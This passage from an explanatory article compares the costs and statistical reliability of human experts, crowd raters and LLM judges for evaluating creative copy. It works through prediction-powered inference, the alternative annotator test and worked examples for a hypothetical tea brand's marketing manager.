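In the study of literary imitations, Chakrabarty and colleagues paid trained writers $75 to judge the quality of ten pairs, or $7.50 a verdict. Three experts therefore cost $22.50 a pair, which would come to $22,500 for 1,000 pairs. They paid general readers about $15 an hour, although Chakrabarty and Dhillon say only that "participants" received $75, which could suggest that both groups got the same. If a general reader took six minutes to read two passages and explain her choice, her verdict cost $1.50. The 19 general readers on each pair would then have cost $28.50,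 more than the three experts.

Crowd work can be much cheaper. For *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025) recruited 420 people to compare pairs of answers to search queries. Five people judged each pair, and each made seven judgements about it, at a reported cost of 6 cents a judgement. The total cost, including pilot studies, fees and tax, was $3,672.54. That is $2.72 a pair, or 54 cents for each person judging a pair.

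In the same study, 10,556 verdicts from GPT-4o cost $44.70, or about 0.4 cents each. Some prompts covered all seven questions at once, so a verdict with its own prompt would cost a little more, though probably still under a cent. *JudgeLM* (2023) put the cost of 100,000 GPT-4 judgements at about $4,000, or 4 cents each.

| Judges for each pair | Cost per verdict | Cost of 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
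| Three trained writers | $7.50 | $22,500 |
| 19 general readers, six minutes each | $1.50 | $28,500 |
| Five crowd raters, answering seven questions | $0.54 per reader | $2,700 |
| GPT-4o, judging in both orders | under $0.01 | under $20 |

The first two rows cover pay only. Marlow's ideas are much shorter than the literary passages and should take less time to judge, though an experienced copywriter may charge more per hour. The model price is old. A current judge that reasons at length produces more text, and providers charge by the token. At a hypothetical price of $20 per million tokens, judging 1,000 pairs in both orders would cost $60 if each verdict used 1,500 tokens.

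### Recruiting, waiting and checking

Experts also take time to find and organise. The practitioners' vote in *Creativity Benchmark* ran for four weeks, whereas a model can judge 1,000 pairs in an afternoon. *EuroExec* (2026), a study of language models on business decisions, notes that the original experts may no longer be available when new models come out. A new group would give different numbers, so the researchers may have to repeat the whole study.

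Researchers who use crowd raters pay for some work that they then discard. Gienapp and colleagues excluded roughly the least reliable quarter of their raters. Discarding a quarter of the verdicts raises the cost of each remaining one by a third.

The main cost of using a model judge is checking its verdicts. Having three experts judge 100 pairs at $7.50 a verdict costs $2,250, over 100 times the GPT-4o bill for all 1,000 pairs. The total is still about a tenth of what the experts would cost for all 1,000 pairs. But if the manager has only 100 pairs to judge, checking the model costs as much as having the experts decide.

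### A crowd study with good results

Gienapp and colleagues concluded that human pairwise judgements were reliable and cost-effective compared with a model's verdicts or scores for single answers. The answers, written by people or GPT-4o, summarised documents found by a search engine, so the task was not creative. Raters said, for example, which answer was easier to follow and which covered more aspects of the topic.

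When raters compared pairs of answers, their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was only 0.19 at first. It rose to 0.41 without the weakest raters, and to 0.48 without pairs that were too similar to tell apart. When raters scored single answers instead, agreement reached only 0.21 after the same kind of correction. Hiring experts wouldn't have settled the closest pairs. Three of the researchers judged 30 of them and agreed barely more than they would have by chance.

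However, the method for finding weak raters estimates competence largely from agreement with other raters, so removing the lowest scorers was bound to raise agreement. The method is reasonable when raters judge which answer covers more of a topic. When they judge campaign ideas, it could remove the people who like Four O'Clock and make the rest look more reliable.

### Why the price of a verdict misleads

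A cheap verdict may contain little information. By the earlier estimate, it takes 24 general readers to judge the quality of literary passages as reliably as three trained writers. At $1.50 a verdict, the general readers cost $36 per pair of passages, compared with $22.50 for the trained writers. General readers are cheaper only if a verdict costs less than 94 cents, which at $15 an hour pays for less than four minutes' work.

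The two groups also have different tastes, so hiring three novelists would be a poor way for the manager to learn what tea drinkers like, even at a low price.

A model judge's verdicts are cheap enough to collect by the thousand, but they all share its bias. Suppose it compares two writing models, A and B, on 10,000 briefs and picks A's idea 60% of the time. The margin of error is about one percentage point, so chance is unlikely to explain A's lead, but the lead could still come from the judge favoring A's style more than copywriters do.

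### Correcting the cheap average

Prediction-powered inference uses a small number of expert verdicts to estimate and remove that bias. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) describes the method for model judges.

Suppose copywriters judge 400 more pairs, chosen at random from the same collection, and pick A 52% of the time. The model judge picks A in 61% of those 400 pairs, so it overstates A's win rate by nine points. Subtracting nine points from its 60% on the other 10,000 pairs gives a corrected win rate of 51%.

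In symbols, let y be a copywriter's verdict and f the judge's, each 1 for A and 0 for B. The copywriters judge n pairs and the model alone judges another N:

estimate = (average f on the N pairs) + (average of y − f on the n pairs)

The average of f contains the judge's bias and the average of y − f contains the same bias with the opposite sign, so they cancel out. The variance is:

variance = Var(f)/N + Var(y − f)/n

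The first term becomes tiny when N is large, so the precision depends almost entirely on how much the judge's errors vary across the n pairs, as *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) also notes. If the judge disagrees with the copywriters on 30% of pairs, the plain correction gives a standard error of 2.7 percentage points, which is worse than the 2.5 points from the copywriters' 400 verdicts alone.

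*PPI++* (2023) solves this with a weight, w:

estimate = (average y on the n pairs) + w × (average f on the N pairs − average f on the n pairs)

A weight of 0 ignores the judge and a weight of 1 gives the plain correction. With unlimited cheap verdicts, the variance is [Var(y) − 2w Cov(y, f) + w² Var(f)]/n, which is smallest when w = Cov(y, f)/Var(f). Substituting that value gives:

variance = Var(y) × (1 − r²)/n

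Here r is the correlation between the judge's verdict and the expert's on the same pair. The variance from n expert verdicts alone is Var(y)/n, so adding the cheap verdicts makes n expert verdicts as precise as n/(1 − r²) expert verdicts alone.

In the example, r is 0.40 and the best weight is about 0.4. The estimate becomes 0.52 + 0.4 × (0.60 − 0.61) = 51.6%, with a margin of error of about 4.5 points. That range includes 50%, so the manager can't tell which model the copywriters prefer, although the judge's results alone seemed conclusive.

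### How far expert verdicts stretch

The middle column below shows how often the judge and the expert agree if each picks A half the time.

| Correlation, r | Agreement on pairs | 100 expert verdicts are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 66.5% | 112 |
| 0.40 | 70% | 119 |
| 0.60 | 80% | 156 |
| 0.90 | 95% | 526 |

So the savings are small unless the judge is very good. They are also limited by how much the experts agree, because no judge can predict which copywriter will be assigned a pair. If two experts' verdicts correlate at κ, a judge's r² with a single expert's verdict can be no higher than κ, and adding the judge can make a set of expert verdicts worth at most 1/(1 − κ) times as many. For the trained writers judging prompted AI text, κ was 0.41, so the limit is 1.7 times. For the general readers it was 0.08, so even a perfect model of their shared taste would make their verdicts worth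 only 9% more. Cheap verdicts therefore help less the more people disagree, and people often disagree about creative work.

Dorner and colleagues prove that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, adding its bias-corrected judgments to expert labels helps no more than doubling the number of expert labels would. In their experiments, larger gains were rare and occurred only when leading models judged much weaker ones. The proof is harder to apply to campaign ideas, where no answer key shows which model is more accurate, but it is a reason to expect model judges to help little in evaluating the newest models.

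If the manager used a correlation between model rankings for r, the formula could greatly overstate what the human verdicts are worth. In Han and Kim's study of chatbot answers, one judge's ranking correlated with the voters' at 0.97, but its kappa on single pairs was only 0.30. Putting 0.97 into the formula would suggest that 100 human verdicts were worth about 1,700, whereas 0.30 gives 110. The median of 0.33 in *Creativity Benchmark* is also a correlation between rankings, so it doesn't show how many verdicts 100 from practitioners would be worth.

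The correction works only if the expert sample is random. If copywriters see only the pairs that were difficult for the judge, the judge's average error on those pairs will probably differ from its error on the rest. A small sample also makes it hard to choose the weight. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that choosing the weight and estimating the variance from the same labels makes the result look more precise than the labels alone, even when the judge's verdicts don't help. This false precision is a serious concern with 20 expert verdicts.

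A better judge saves more because it raises r. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) describes how to adjust a judge's confidence after it gives its verdicts, so that it isn't overconfident about particular groups of answers, such as those by models from its own family. The adjustment reduced these biases and improved the judge's predictions of human preferences. The manager would still need a random expert sample to measure the remaining error.

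### Can the model replace a person?

Prediction-powered inference keeps experts involved however good the judge is. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a test of whether a model can take over from them:

1. At least three people and the model judge the same items, usually 50 to 100 chosen at random.
2. The researcher sets aside one person and checks, for each item, whether that person or the model agrees better with the remaining people.
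3. She works out how often the model does at least as well as the person, and how often the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
4. She subtracts an allowance from the person's share, because people cost more, and tests whether the model's share is significantly higher than the result. Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for other skilled people and 0.1 for crowd raters.
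5. She repeats this for each person and corrects for having run several tests.
6. The model passes if it beats at least half of the people.

Suppose three copywriters judge 100 pairs. The first copywriter agrees with her colleagues better than the model does on 20 pairs, the model does better on 15, and they tie on 65. The model therefore does at least as well on 80% of pairs and the copywriter on 85%. With the allowance of 0.2, the model has to beat 65%, and its 80% is significantly higher (p ≈ 0.006). With an allowance of 0.1, it has to beat 75%, and its 80% isn't significantly higher (p ≈ 0.20). The allowance can decide the outcome, so the manager should set it before seeing the verdicts.

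Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on ten sets of human judgements. With the right prompt, at least one model passed the test for nine of the ten sets. The exception was MT-Bench, in which experts compared pairs of chatbot answers. That task is the most like the manager's.

*AltRA-Test*, which doesn't need the same people to judge every item, gives more recent results. Across 20 datasets, models passed in 35% of the combinations tested when they reasoned step by step, and in 47% when each used its best prompt. No model passed on persuasiveness, which is probably the task closest to advertising. Agreement among three people on that task was 0.31, and replacing one of them with a model lowered it to between 0.01 and 0.18.

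### What a pass allows

Passing the test justifies using the model in place of another person from the same group, for similar items and with the same prompt and model version. It doesn't show that the group judged well. A researcher could help a model pass by recruiting careless raters, so Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report how well their raters agreed. They also offer a version for a manager with only one trusted expert, which tests whether the model or a group of non-experts matches the expert better. Weak non-experts would also make that version too easy to pass.

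A model can also pass without telling good work from bad. In one of the ten datasets, people gave news summaries the top score for consistency 89% of the time. Mistral, a small model, passed on that criterion because it gave the top score about as often, while stronger models gave it only about 30% of the time. Across all the criteria, Mistral's scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with people's scores.

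Passing the test also doesn't put a useful limit on bias in the average. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that agrees with experts 85% of the time can still misstate a win rate by 15 points in either direction if all its mistakes favour the same side. In the copywriter example, the model could pass even if all its mistakes favoured A. The manager would still need to measure that bias before using the model to compare two writing models.

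### Screening 10,000 product lines

Suppose Marlow's online shop needs 10,000 one-line product descriptions, and the manager wants to catch any that are false or embarrassing. A copywriter charges $1 to check a line, so checking everything would cost $10,000.

The model judge rejects 800 lines and accepts 9,200. The copywriter reads all 800 rejects, finds that 200 are bad and restores the other 600. She also reads a random 500 of the accepted lines and finds five bad ones, or 1%. That suggests about 92 bad lines among the 9,200, so the judge has caught roughly 68% of the bad copy (200 of 292). The checks have cost $1,300.

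Reading the remaining 8,700 lines would cost $8,700 and find about 87 more bad ones, or $100 per bad line found. The manager can stop if a bad line is just a slightly dull description, but she should pay to have the rest read if it could be a false health claim. These estimates are based on only five bad lines, so the true rate could be from 0.3% to 2.3%, and the cost of finding each bad line from about $300 down to $43. Reading another 500 accepted lines would narrow this range.

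Sampling the accepted pile works better here than a plain correction to the overall average. According to the variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), correcting the judge's rejection rate with 500 lines drawn from all 10,000 would give a standard error of 1.2 percentage points. Using only the copywriter's verdicts on those 500 lines would give 0.75 points. The correction does worse because most of the judge's rejections are false alarms, which add noise.

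If the manager puts examples in the judge's prompt, she should include equal numbers of accepted and rejected lines. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) found that a judge given more accepted than rejected examples accepted far more answers than people did, which inflated the measured accuracy on one test by 26.8 points. Giving it more rejected examples had no such effect. A screening judge biased towards acceptance would let more bad lines through.

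### Choosing between two writing models

Next, the manager must choose between paying for model A and paying for model B. She wants an 80% chance of detecting a real preference if copywriters choose A's ideas 55% of the time. With copywriters alone, she needs about 780 verdicts on different pairs, which cost about $5,900 at $7.50 each.

If her model judge agrees with the copywriters on 70% of pairs, unlimited verdicts from it reduce this to about 660 and save her around $900. If it agrees on 80%, she needs about 500 and saves around $2,100. The model's verdicts on 10,000 pairs would cost less than $200 at GPT-4o's old price, so even the smaller saving would more than cover that cost. She can also use the copywriters' verdicts to measure how good the judge is, so she doesn't need to pay for a separate validation study.

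She could start with 200 copywriter verdicts, calculate r, and then decide how many more to buy. If r is close to zero, the judge isn't worth using. She should fix the total number before checking which model is ahead, because stopping as soon as one seems to be winning would make a chance lead look real.

A smaller preference may not be worth measuring. Detecting a true win rate of 52% would take about 4,900 copywriter verdicts and cost nearly $37,000. Most companies would do better to choose the cheaper model.

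### Picking one campaign idea

Finally, the manager has to pick a single campaign idea. Prediction-powered inference can't help, because knowing that the judge overrates A's ideas by nine points on average doesn't show whether it is wrong about The Other Cup.

A copywriter can read 20 ideas of under 50 words each in ten minutes. Hiring four copywriters to judge that few would cost very little compared with the campaign, so a model judge would save almost nothing.

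With 200 ideas, the model judge can make a shortlist. An idea's quality here means the average score it would get from a very large group of copywriters. If two copywriters' scores correlate at 0.30, the average score of four copywriters correlates with quality at about 0.8. If the model judge's score correlates with quality at 0.4, all the scores follow bell curves, and the judge's errors are unrelated to the copywriters', the expected results are as follows.

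| Method | Ideas each copywriter reads | Winner's quality, in standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|
| The judge picks from all 200 | 0 | 1.10 |
| Copywriters pick from a random 20 | 20 | 1.49 |
| The judge shortlists 20 and copywriters pick | 20 | 2.05 |
| Copywriters pick from all 200 | 200 | 2.20 |

Four copywriters who read 20 random ideas do better than the model judge does when it reads all 200. But if the model first chooses the 20, the copywriters get 93% of the benefit of reading all 200 with a tenth of the work.

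The calculation assumes that the judge's mistakes are random. If the judge always marks down ideas that involve silence, Four O'Clock will never reach the copywriters, however good it is. The manager could reserve five of the 20 places for ideas picked at random from those the judge rejected. If the copywriters often choose one of these, she should stop using the judge to make shortlists.
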